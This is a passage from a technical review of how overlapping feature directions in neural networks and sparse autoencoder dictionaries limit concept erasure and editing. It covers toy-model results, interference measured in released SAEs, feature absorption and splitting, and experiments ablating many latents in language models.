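Features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions if there was room, while features that never occurred together often got opposite ones. Samanta and colleagues later measured this tendency in 1,200 small networks. Two features became nearly opposite in 5% of networks when they were left independent, and in 48% when co-occurrence was suppressed as strongly as the set-up allowed. Their method also changed how often each feature appeared, so co-occurrence may not explain the whole increase.

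This arrangement suits coefficient edits because the features an editor is most likely to confuse seldom occur together. It also makes damage from projection easy to miss. If two features with opposite directions never occur together, an engineer who erases one and tests the network only on inputs that contained it will not see the harm to the other.

Elhage and colleagues warned that some of these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their small networks. Larger versions do look less geometric. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features. Narrow networks left some features out entirely. The share of features stored rose with width, reaching 100% at a critical width roughly proportional to $k\log(F/k)$. The width needed by a sparse decoder grows in the same way. Guo and colleagues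 predicted the loss well by treating interference as random noise at the level of the Welch bound, without assuming pairs or polygons. Random dictionaries may therefore be a better model than regular polygons for wide networks with many active features.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, likewise found that 160 features in 20 dimensions each overlapped slightly with many others. Bal also found that stopping training too early can make features appear to be in superposition. In a network with 20 dimensions for 20 very sparse features, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

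### Erasing one member of a group

Projecting out one member of an antipodal pair also deletes the other. A weaker linear edit preserves more of the feature to be kept but also leaves more of the unwanted one. For example, an edit that halves the unwanted feature also halves its partner. Samanta and colleagues show that if a linear map moves the retained unit direction by at most $\delta$ and shrinks the unwanted one to length at most $\varepsilon$, then $\delta+\varepsilon\ge1$.

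In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant directions at 144 degrees. Projecting out one feature removes about 10% of each neighbour's squared length and about 65% of each distant feature's. The four remaining features then lie on a single line, two pointing each way. The two that point the same way have lengths of 0.95 and 0.59, so a distant feature at full strength gives the same activation as a neighbour at 62% strength. Erasing any second feature removes the other three as well.

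The damage from several erasures therefore depends on which features the engineer erases together. Suppose 100 dimensions hold 200 features in 100 antipodal pairs. Erasing 50 features from 50 different pairs destroys 50 others, but erasing both members of 25 pairs destroys no others. The earlier formula for average loss applies only to the first choice, because it requires the erased directions to be independent. Erasing the features one at a time, each from the original representation, would destroy one other feature per erasure in both cases, so adding up those results would overestimate the joint damage in the second.

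Coefficient edits work better on these shapes. If one feature in a pentagon is active, its readout is the largest of the five, and subtracting only that feature's contribution is exact. Applying a ReLU to each readout isn't enough to isolate the feature, because the two neighbours' readouts are also positive, at 31% of the active feature's value. The trained networks cut off these false readings with a slightly negative bias, which also hides features that are present but weak.

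### Testing edits on known features

Many toy experiments vary overlap indirectly, by changing sparsity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) does this with 100 features in 20 dimensions to test whether overlap makes a network easier to fool with small changes to its input. Elhage and colleagues had already found that this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. But changing sparsity also changes how many features each input contains, so this design can't fully separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number of features per input.

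Samanta and colleagues avoided that problem by setting the angle. They built 30 networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions, then tried to remove B. The table gives the error on A and how well the network's output detects B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | Detection of B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
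| Projecting out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Training the output to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.020 |

Given how the inputs were generated, a network that always reported A as absent would have an error of 0.041 on A. Both erasures left the error slightly higher than that. Suppressing B's output did not affect the reading of A, but it left B represented inside the network.

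Bal tested whether switching off an SAE latent removes the feature it matches. A toy network had eight dimensions to store 32 features of decreasing importance. It stored the 22 most important and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and looked for a latent whose direction closely matched each stored feature. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, so switching them off did nothing. In a poorly trained SAE, this was true of 17.

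Antipodal pairs explain the failures in the good SAE. One latent's direction can match both features in a pair, apart from the sign. But a latent's value cannot be negative, so it responds to only one of them, and setting it to zero has no effect on the other. Steering backwards along the same direction can still add that other feature precisely. Bal found both results in five antipodal pairs. An SAE may therefore be able to add more features than it can remove, and a close match between directions doesn't show that either edit will work.

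### The training loss can decide what an editor can read

Borobia and colleagues asked how the training objective affects overlap. They trained 400 small networks, choosing the width, the number of features, the sparsity and the loss. Some networks minimised the usual squared error ($L^2$ loss), and others minimised the fourth power of the error ($L^4$ loss), which penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones.

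The choice of loss strongly affected the dictionaries. In $L^4$ networks with twice as many features as dimensions, the best linear readouts had a mean squared interference within 0.1% of the Welch minimum. In $L^2$ networks of the same shape, it was between 19 and 32 times the minimum. Some features in the $L^2$ networks had much shorter vectors than others, and combinations of the remaining features could approximate the short ones.

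Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active before some linear detector fails. They treated each feature as either on or off and looked for the hardest feature to detect and the worst combination of other active features. Linear detectors can detect every feature as long as the number of active features is below the value shown in the table.

| Width | $L^2$ training | $L^4$ training | Untrained random dictionary |
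|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

At a width of 400, linear rules can detect every feature with up to ten active after $L^4$ training, but after $L^2$ training they cannot detect at least one feature once two are active. An editor relying on linear detection would sometimes miss that feature or subtract it when it was absent. This is a worst-case result, and most features in the $L^2$ networks may be easier to detect.

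The compared networks differed only in their loss, so the loss must have caused the difference. The number of active features an editor can handle therefore depends on more than $F$ and $d$. The benefit of $L^4$ training comes from the dictionary, since the limit didn't improve when Borobia and colleagues froze a random dictionary and trained only the readout. Doubling the number of features at a width of 200 reduced the limit from 8.04 to 5.62.

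Before training the widest networks, Borobia and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the three smaller widths and recorded a prediction of 10.79 for width 400. The measured value was 10.51, or 2.6% lower. This confirms the growth is regular, but a two-parameter curve through three points is weak evidence for any particular law. The advantage over random dictionaries also shrank, from 42% at width 50 to 18% at width 400. The researchers point out that every network got the same number of training steps, so the widest may have needed more. They can't say whether the advantage would persist at the widths of language models.

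### Overlap and forgetting

Training a network on new material also changes its existing features, without anyone choosing to edit them. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues studied this in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), using an artificial setting where they fixed the features in advance. One frozen network turned sparse lists of features into signals, and another assigned each list a class. A third network learned to predict the class from the signal. It trained on a series of tasks, each with its own set of features, and kept seeing some examples from earlier tasks.

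At intervals, the researchers switched on each feature by itself and recorded the resulting activation, $w_i$. They used the length of $w_i$ as the feature's strength. To measure overlap, they projected all the other features' activations onto the direction of $w_i$ and added up the squared lengths of the projections.

Sparser features overlapped more. Overlap dipped when a new task began and then rose again, trending upward over the whole series. But high overlap alone didn't make the network forget. Strong features mostly kept their strength even when they overlapped heavily with others, while features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost the most strength.

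Wasilewski and colleagues described this pattern with a fitted equation that predicts a feature's rate of change from its strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared. The coefficients varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects were stable. The experiment set sparsity but only observed overlap, so the equation describes an association. The overlap measure also rises when other features grow stronger, even if the angles between features don't change. A feature's length doesn't measure the network's accuracy on the tasks that use it.

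Samanta and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on some features can damage others. In one experiment, they started from networks that had learned to suppress feature B's output, let the compressing weights change again, and applied the training loss only to the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the activation still weakened. In related runs that kept the penalty on B, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear classifier's score for detecting B fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Networks also lost information about B when A and B started with perpendicular directions, so overlap between the two wasn't necessary.

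### Penalising overlap in a language model

Miller and colleagues carried the idea from toy networks to a language model by changing the overlap between an SAE's latents and measuring the effect on edits. They motivate the experiment with a theorem. Suppose an ideal network computes its output probabilities from the true feature values, as $\mathrm{softmax}(Ax)$ for some matrix $A$. The actual network reads each feature with that feature's own direction, so it uses $Gx$ in place of $x$, where $G=W^\top W$. Now raise feature $j$ by $\delta$. Before the softmax, the outputs of the two networks differ by

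$$A(G-I)(x+\delta e_j),$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If the directions were perpendicular, $G$ would be the identity and the difference would vanish.

The matrix $A$ stretches any vector by at most some factor $\lVert A\rVert$, and the softmax at least halves the size of any difference. Column $j$ of $G-I$ contains the overlaps between feature $j$ and all the others. Write $\bar\mu$ for the mean squared overlap in the dictionary. If each input has $k$ randomly chosen active features, with independent values of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error in the output, averaged over the choice of $j$, is at most

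$$\tfrac12\lVert A\rVert^2\,(F-1)\,\bar\mu\,\big(k\sigma^2+\delta^2\big).$$

The $k\sigma^2$ term comes from interference present before the edit, and the $\delta^2$ term comes from the edit itself. The same argument covers $q$ simultaneous edits. If their signs are random, $q\delta^2$ replaces $\delta^2$, so the edits' contribution to the bound grows linearly with $q$.

The bound is very loose for a real model. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2. At the Gemma shape, $(F-1)\bar\mu$ is at least 27.4, so the bound is informative only if $\lVert A\rVert^2(k\sigma^2+\delta^2)$ is below about 0.15. Miller and colleagues inserted features at a strength of 200. The theorem gives a reason to expect less overlap to help, but it can't predict how much damage an edit does.

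They took an existing SAE with 65,536 latents and trained it further on worked mathematics problems, adding to its loss a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of squared inner products between pairs of latent directions. Computing the inner product for every pair would be too slow, so each training step used a random sample of 1,024 latents. They then froze the latents' directions, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and trained small adjustments to the model around it. They did this for four values of $\lambda$, including zero.

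The main test used latents for 12 male first names. The researchers put each name into 30 word problems and exchanged its latent for each of the 11 others, which gave 3,960 examples. Wherever the original name's latent was active, they set it to zero and inserted the replacement. The correct new name appeared in 62.2% of answers with no penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The share of correct solutions didn't change significantly, staying between 60% and 66% for every combination of penalty and insertion strength they tried.

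The penalty helped the model write the new name but made no visible difference to removing the old one. At the chosen strength, every version of the model dropped the original name almost every time, so the unpenalised dictionary was good enough for erasure alone in this test.

Two further measures checked for side effects. One is the share of the unedited answer's tokens that reappear in the same order in the edited answer. The other compares how often the model used each latent with and without the edit, and is zero if the edit changes nothing.

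| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original wording kept | Change in latents used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Only the strictest penalty did better than no penalty, and only slightly. The two weaker penalties reduced the overlap between latents but made both measures worse. If overlap alone controlled side effects, the results should have improved steadily as the penalty became stricter.

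Results for other concepts were also mixed. With animals, the strictest penalty barely changed how often the new animal appeared (93.4%, up from 90.6%), but correct solutions rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. With locations, the new word appeared slightly less often (56.4% of answers, down from 60.0%). Miller and colleagues note that answers to these problems often have no reason to mention the location. In a repeat of the name test on Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably.

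The design makes it hard to attribute the gains to smaller overlaps. The strictest penalty left only about two thirds as many latents in use, which might itself have made edits cleaner. Gemma had only one SAE per penalty, so the error bars reflect variation across examples but not across training runs. The names were also irrelevant to the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so unchanged accuracy is a lenient test of isolation.

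Other penalties can also make edits cleaner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that penalising large weights made steering succeed more often, and in some settings made the latents' directions more nearly perpendicular than random ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares autoencoders that differ only in the penalty on their latents. An $L^1$ penalty, which drives many latents to exactly zero, led to less drift towards or away from non-target classes than an $L^2$ penalty, while steering reached the target about equally well with both. Sparsity may therefore account for some of the benefit that researchers attribute to orthogonality.

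Each test by Miller and colleagues, including those in the appendix, replaces one concept with another, which they describe as being able to "swap two concepts". None changes two concepts independently, such as a name and an animal in the same problem. Bal also edited features individually, and Samanta and colleagues had a single target. These experiments can show that overlap, or a particular training choice, causes damage from one edit. They don't show whether the damage from several edits grows like $\sqrt q$, as random overlaps would imply, or faster because related features push in the same direction.

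Experiments on toy networks could settle that question for small dictionaries, since a researcher could erase 1, 10 and 100 known features and compare every output with the correct one. Nobody has an equivalent set of correct outputs for a language model. Shi and colleagues say the field still lacks a known inventory of features for a trained model, which would let researchers directly count the features that can be read.

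## What dictionaries from trained models show

Researchers have no inventory of a trained model's features, so they can only check indirectly whether its feature directions are as evenly spread as the calculations assume. They do this by measuring the dictionaries that SAEs learn and matrices from the model's own weights. If a dictionary is uneven, the model's directions may crowd together in places, which would change how many features an engineer can edit. The SAE may also, or instead, have described the model's features badly, which would make the dictionary a poor guide to what an edit will do.

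### Interference in 40 released matrices

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 matrices that other groups had published. Of these, 24 are SAE dictionaries and 16 are weight matrices from the feed-forward blocks of one language model, LFM2.5-350M. They call all 40 SAE dictionaries in their introduction, but their abstract and itemised results both give the 24 and 16 split. Each column of these weight matrices is the direction that one neuron adds to the activation, so these 16 involve no SAE. They scaled every column to length one, calculated its leverage, and compared the interference under the best linear readouts with the Welch bound. The table gives some of the results.

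| Matrix | Columns per dimension | Mean squared interference above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on Qwen3-8B, layer 17 | 16 | 20.2% |
| SAE on Qwen3-8B, layer 30 | 16 | 1.8% |
| SAE on Qwen3-1.7B, layer 27 | 16 | 0.6% |
| SAE on Pythia-160m | 85 | 7.3% |
| SAE on SmolLM2-135M, layer 18 | 64 | 13.5% |
| Weights of LFM2.5-350M, layer 4 | 4.5 | 6.1% |
| Random directions, worst of seven shapes | 5.3 | 0.05% |

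All 40 matrices had more interference than random directions of the same shape, and their interference exceeded the bound by 0.6–20%. Their leverages also varied more, with a standard deviation of 9–47% of the mean, compared with at most 2% for random directions.

These differences are small on average. An excess of 20% in the mean square adds less than 10% to the typical size of the interference, so estimates of average readout error from random dictionaries carry over fairly well, but estimates of projection damage may not. Leverage hardly changes when all the directions share a large common component, as in the earlier example where every pair had a cosine of 0.9. A dictionary can therefore be close to the bound even though projecting out one direction removes most of the length of the others.

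Layer mattered much more than dictionary size. In the Qwen models, SAEs from middle layers tended to be the least even, and those from the last layer measured were the most even. The other models did not follow this pattern. In Pythia-160m, the excess stayed at about 7% when the number of latents increased sixteenfold.

### The worst-separated feature

Uneven leverage does more harm to the worst feature than to the average one. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and a detector reports feature $i$ whenever an inner product with the activation passes a threshold. If the feature's leverage $\ell_i$ is low, small amounts of many other features can imitate it. There are numbers $z_j$ such that

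$$w_i=\sum_{j\ne i}z_j w_j,\qquad \sum_{j\ne i} z_j^2=\frac{\ell_i}{1-\ell_i}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the $z_j$ add up to at most $\sqrt{(F-1)\,\ell_i/(1-\ell_i)}$. Now move the negative terms to the left side of the first equation. The left side becomes an average of activations in which feature $i$ is on, and the right side becomes an average of activations in which it is off. If the two averages are equal, no threshold can separate all the inputs in one group from all those in the other. For $\ell_i\le\tfrac12$, this happens at the latest when the number of active features reaches

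$$1+\sqrt{\frac{(F-1)\,\ell_i}{1-\ell_i}}.$$

At the Gemma shape, a feature with average leverage is certain to fail this test by the time 50 features are active. A feature with half the average leverage is certain to fail by the time 36 are active, and one with a tenth of the average by the time 17 are.

All 40 matrices reached guaranteed failure at between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions of the same shape. This comparison is more informative than the thresholds, because the SAEs keep 50 or 64 latents active, and at all but one of the shapes even a perfectly even dictionary would fail with that many active. The result concerns one feature and the worst combination of others, which an editor may never meet. But failure can also come well before the formula guarantees it. In one small network, the formula gave 11 when the true limit was about 4.

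Borobia and colleagues worked from the matrices alone, so they could not tell which latents ever switch on. Latents that never do are called dead, and they affect the leverage of all the others without affecting any edit. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In a standard design that keeps about 128 latents active, 80% were dead. That left about 26,000 live latents, or 6 per dimension instead of 32. For a dictionary of only the live latents, the Welch bound on the total squared shift from a unit edit falls from 31 to about 5. Chaudhry and colleagues left out the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, so the dead share is probably higher than in most released SAEs.

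### One concept in several latents

A small SAE may have one latent for French text where a larger one has separate latents for French news, French recipes and so on, which researchers call splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal case where the narrower latents share the original's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. If four latents take equal shares of the original's energy (its average squared value), each one's pattern of activity has a similarity of only ½ to the original's, even though their directions are identical. On this scale, 1 means the two patterns are proportional.

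Splitting of this kind doesn't affect projection erasure, because removing the shared direction removes all four latents along with one dimension. A coefficient edit has to find and change all four. Someone who changes only the latent for French news will leave the one for French recipes unchanged, and may wrongly conclude that the model has a second, hidden copy of the concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues give a well-known example in *A is for Absorption* (2025): a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S stayed off for the word "short", which had a latent of its own. Two perpendicular directions are enough to explain why. Let $w_s$ stand for "starts with S" and $w_t$ for "is the word *short*". The second feature never occurs without the first, so the activation for "short" is $w_s+w_t$. An SAE could represent it with two latents, each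 at 1. It could also use the single direction

$$\frac{w_s+w_t}{\sqrt2}$$

at a value of $\sqrt2$, and keep the general latent for all other words starting with S. Both options rebuild every activation exactly. Training rewards sparsity, so it prefers the option with one active latent.

The two learned directions now overlap by 0.71, although the model's own directions are perpendicular. The edits go wrong in different ways:

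- Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does nothing on "short", where the latent was already off.
- Setting the "short" latent to zero also removes the information that the word starts with S.
- Projecting out the "short" latent's direction takes away half the squared length of $w_s$ on every word that starts with S.
- Projecting out the general latent's direction works perfectly. It removes $w_s$ everywhere, including on "short", and leaves $w_t$ intact.

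Coefficient edits did less damage than projection in the earlier calculations because they change nothing when the feature is absent. That advantage depends on the latent being active whenever the feature is present. With absorption, a coefficient edit has to change the general latent and every specific latent that has absorbed part of it. Zeroing those specific latents would also delete their own concepts. To keep "short" while removing its first letter, the edit would have to replace the absorbing latent's contribution with $w_t$, a direction that is not in the dictionary.

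Splitting may not get steadily worse as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* derives conditions under which larger SAEs recover a growing list of the model's most common features, including general features whose specific versions also have latents. The paper tests this on three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and biological species) with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. Recovery at every level of each hierarchy was best at one of the two largest sizes. Sometimes a general feature faded as the SAE grew, then returned at larger sizes. A concept that is split at one size may therefore be whole again in a much larger dictionary, if the number of active latents is suitable.

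### One concept in several dimensions

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, where each day has its own direction but all seven lie in one plane. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days overlap by 0.62, and days three steps apart by −0.90. Projecting out Monday removes 39% of the squared length of Tuesday and Sunday, 5% of Wednesday and Saturday, and 81% of Thursday and Friday, and leaves the remainder of all six on a single line.

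A dictionary with seven latents for the days of the week would look crowded because the model does put the days close together, but treating them as seven separate features is misleading. If no other features use the plane the days lie in, each day has a leverage of 2/7, or 0.29. That is eight times the average at the Gemma shape, which is 1/28 because 28 latents share each dimension on average. A small group of latents can therefore overlap strongly with one another and still be well separated from everything else.

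A concept represented along a curve can span more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. Suppose a model represents an angle $\theta$ by the four numbers $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$. The angle alone determines all four numbers, but the curve they trace spans four dimensions, so a linear eraser has to remove all four to leave no information about $\theta$.

This changes the count for fixed linear erasers. If each of $q$ concepts takes up $m$ dimensions of its own, and $r$ independent features must stay exact, the limit becomes

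$$mq+r\le d.$$

For approximate preservation, the earlier formula now uses the number of dimensions removed instead of the number of features. Removing 100 dimensions at the Gemma shape therefore still removes about 4% of the other features' squared length on average. The table shows how many concepts can be erased by removing that many dimensions.

| Dimensions per concept | Example | Concepts at which nothing else survives | Concepts at an average loss of about 4% |
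|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single direction | 2,304 | 100 |
| 2 | A circle, such as days of the week | 1,152 | 50 |
| 4 | The curve above | 576 | 25 |
| 17 | Parts of speech, as LEACE removed them from BERT | 135 | 5 |

When concepts share dimensions, erasing all of them removes fewer dimensions in total, but erasing only one damages the others. A coefficient edit avoids most of this loss, but it requires estimating $m$ numbers for each concept. A circular concept has $m = 2$, so an input with ten of them is about as hard to decode as one with twenty ordinary features.

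### Whether latents are the model's own units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents break down into smaller parts, which they should not do if they are the model's basic units. The test trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and read 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them to rebuild each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions.

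The parts often made sense. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. This is strong evidence that latents share components and that their overlaps are therefore far from random, but it doesn't explain why they share them. The model may represent Einstein only as a combination of general features, which the SAE has merged into one latent because they often occur together. Setting the latent to zero would then be a mistake, since it would also remove "scientist" from the text about Einstein. Or the model may have a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts, in which case setting the latent to zero would be a precise edit.

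Basic units should also reappear in a retrained SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the 131,000 latents in one SAE had a match in the other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by contrast, reports that about 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% also had matches in an SAE trained on different text, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, mostly produced no matches and never more than 15%.

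These results conflict less than they appear to. If SAEs recover the most common features first, a small SAE should contain mostly stable features, and a large SAE should add many rare ones that vary between training runs. The higher figures also come from models that turn whole texts into vectors, whereas Llama 3 8B generates text. Of 4,096 latents, 70% is about 2,900, which is similar to the usual number of dimensions in such vectors. The 70% result therefore supports a stable core of common features, but does not by itself show that the core has many times more features than the activation has dimensions.

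The answer also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but always be active together in fixed proportion, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. A third measure is the similarity between the effects of removing each latent. When the rest of the network acts linearly, this equals the similarity of their activity times the cosine between their directions after the network has transformed them. Perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect on the output, so counting them as two separate editing targets would count one behaviour twice.

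Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole dictionaries by matching energy between their latents. Each latent can divide its energy among several counterparts, and the best matching pairs latents that are active on the same inputs. Two SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories each had a latent that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's energy was matched to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. A one-to-one list of matches would not show this difference.

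Most of the mismatch between runs came from weaker latents. In SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger model trained on children's stories, the strongest latents held half the energy but accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch, while the weakest held a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. So an edit to a strong latent is more likely to have an equivalent in another SAE than an edit to a weak one.

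Disagreement between SAEs about individual directions is sometimes harmless, because the different directions can span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in the first has a cosine above ½ with any in the second, so a matching test would find no shared features. But both SAEs can reconstruct every point in the plane, and projecting out all three latents gives the same result in either case. Erasing a whole group of related latents can therefore be more reproducible than erasing one of its members.

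Standard tests also cannot settle whether a latent matches a direction the model uses. These tests include checking whether a verbal description predicts when the latent is active, and whether an edit along its direction changes the output. Shi and colleagues cite experiments that held SAE directions close to their random starting points during training. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

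### Which overlaps belong to the model

The best evidence that unevenness comes from the model is a comparison of SAEs on trained and untrained networks. EleutherAI released SAEs for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and for the same layers of a copy with random weights, using the same data and training method. Borobia and colleagues found that interference was 0.4–0.7% above the Welch bound in the SAEs on the random copy and 1–14% above it in those on the trained model. The trained model's SAE had more interference in all ten pairs. Fitting an SAE does not produce this much unevenness on its own, so something about the trained activations must be responsible.

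An uneven dictionary need not come from crowded feature directions. A trained model also has more meaningful features, many of them in hierarchies, and hierarchies lead SAEs to absorb one feature into another. An SAE could therefore produce an uneven dictionary even if the model's directions were perfectly even. The comparison also covers only one model.

The 16 weight matrices avoid this problem because their directions come from the model itself. They too were less even than random directions, ranging from 0.8% above the bound in layer 14 to 6% in layer 4, and perhaps more elsewhere. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated features, so these are directions the model writes along rather than feature directions. Together with the circle of weekdays, the matrices make it likely that real features overlap unevenly, but they don't show by how much.

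Evidence that SAEs add overlap of their own is more direct, because researchers can test it on features they have designed. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 general concepts and three more specific ones under each of three of them. The specific concepts' directions were perpendicular to the general ones. Trained on this data, two common kinds of SAE still learned specific latents that leaned towards their general ones. A third kind, designed to learn general concepts first, kept the two levels apart but gave specific concepts under the same parent partly opposite directions that they did not have in the data.

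Costa and colleagues also built an SAE with a greedy encoder, which selects one latent at a time. It recovered the correct angles as long as concepts on the same level did not overlap too much. An overlap between two latents may therefore reflect the choice of SAE as much as the model, at least when features form a hierarchy. However, the test used only twenty concepts, and nobody can check the angles in a language model this way.

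Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar dependence on the SAE in real models. On Pythia 70M, two latents in a standard SAE with 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions had an overlap of 0.99, while the largest overlap among random directions would be about 0.23. Projecting out one latent's direction would remove 98% of the other's squared length. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest overlap was 1.000 to three decimal places, so two latents had practically the same direction. Training with a different penalty reduced the largest overlap to 0.585 with about the same number of active latents.

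Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, so Llama alone cannot explain the near-duplicates. But the second dictionary explained only 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for the first, so it may have avoided crowded regions by failing to represent them. When both SAEs used about 128 latents at a time, the one trained with the new penalty explained 47% of the variance, and its largest overlap rose back to 0.989.

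Another approach is to penalise overlap directly, as Miller and colleagues did. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and reports 65% less absorption than in an ordinary SAE and 9% more distinct features, with similar performance on most other tests. Because the penalty removed so much absorption with so little effect on performance elsewhere, much of the overlap in ordinary dictionaries probably comes from the way SAEs are trained.

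Orthogonal latents can also hide overlap between the model's features. Suppose the model's own directions are $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, but a penalty leads the SAE to learn the two coordinate axes instead. An input containing only feature 2 then activates both latents, at 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the first latent to zero to remove feature 1 takes away 36% of feature 2's squared length, even though feature 1 was absent. Projecting out $w_1$ would do the same damage. A dictionary with the correct, overlapping directions could avoid this by activating only the latent for feature 2.

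Coefficient edits therefore depend more on whether the latents active on the same input can be told apart than on low overlap across the whole dictionary. Costa and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap in vision models, using the largest total overlap between one latent and a group of others. Their one-at-a-time SAE learned dictionaries with more total overlap than standard SAEs, but the latents it used together on an input overlapped less. The standard dictionaries would therefore be better for projecting features out, though the one-at-a-time dictionaries might be better for coefficient edits.

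## Editing several concepts in activations

Researchers have switched off or overwritten dozens of SAE latents at once in running models, and in one case the whole dictionary. Steering studies seldom combine more than three vectors. The researchers measured damage with a few classifiers, benchmarks or ratings of the output, so they could have missed other harm.

### Switching off many latents

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's decisions and switches off those that should be irrelevant. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

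They traced the classifier's accuracy to 67 latents and looked at the text that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, set those to zero, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

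| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen by a person (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
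| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Profession accuracy rose after the ablation because the classifier had been relying on gender, and this rise hides any damage the ablation did. Retraining on the biased data reveals some of that damage, because it recovered 4.6 points of profession accuracy even though the data cannot teach a classifier to separate profession from gender. The edited activations therefore still contained information about profession that a classifier fitted to the original activations could not fully use. Frozen models have the same difficulty with the output of LEACE.

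The researchers also removed 43 of 46 latents from a classifier on Gemma 2 2B. Worst-group accuracy rose again, but the gain depended more on retraining. Removing the same number of random latents changed almost nothing in either model. This is a weak control because random latents are seldom active, and zeroing an inactive latent has no effect. The 55 latents in Pythia came from several parts of the network, so the researchers did not remove 55 directions from any single activation.

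Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, ablated progressively more SAE latents in Gemma 2 as it answered factual questions. They ranked the latents by how active they were and measured how much ablating them reduced the probability of the correct answer. Removing the single most active latent cut the probability by about 60%, three times as much as removing the most active neuron. Removing every latent above a threshold cut it by about 85%, compared with about 45% for neurons. In a separate comparison on the 2B model, ablating SAE latents cut the probability by 73%, compared with 5% for random directions.

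The effect on the target fact levels off quickly as the editor removes more latents. Damage to other facts could keep growing, but this experiment measured only the target fact.

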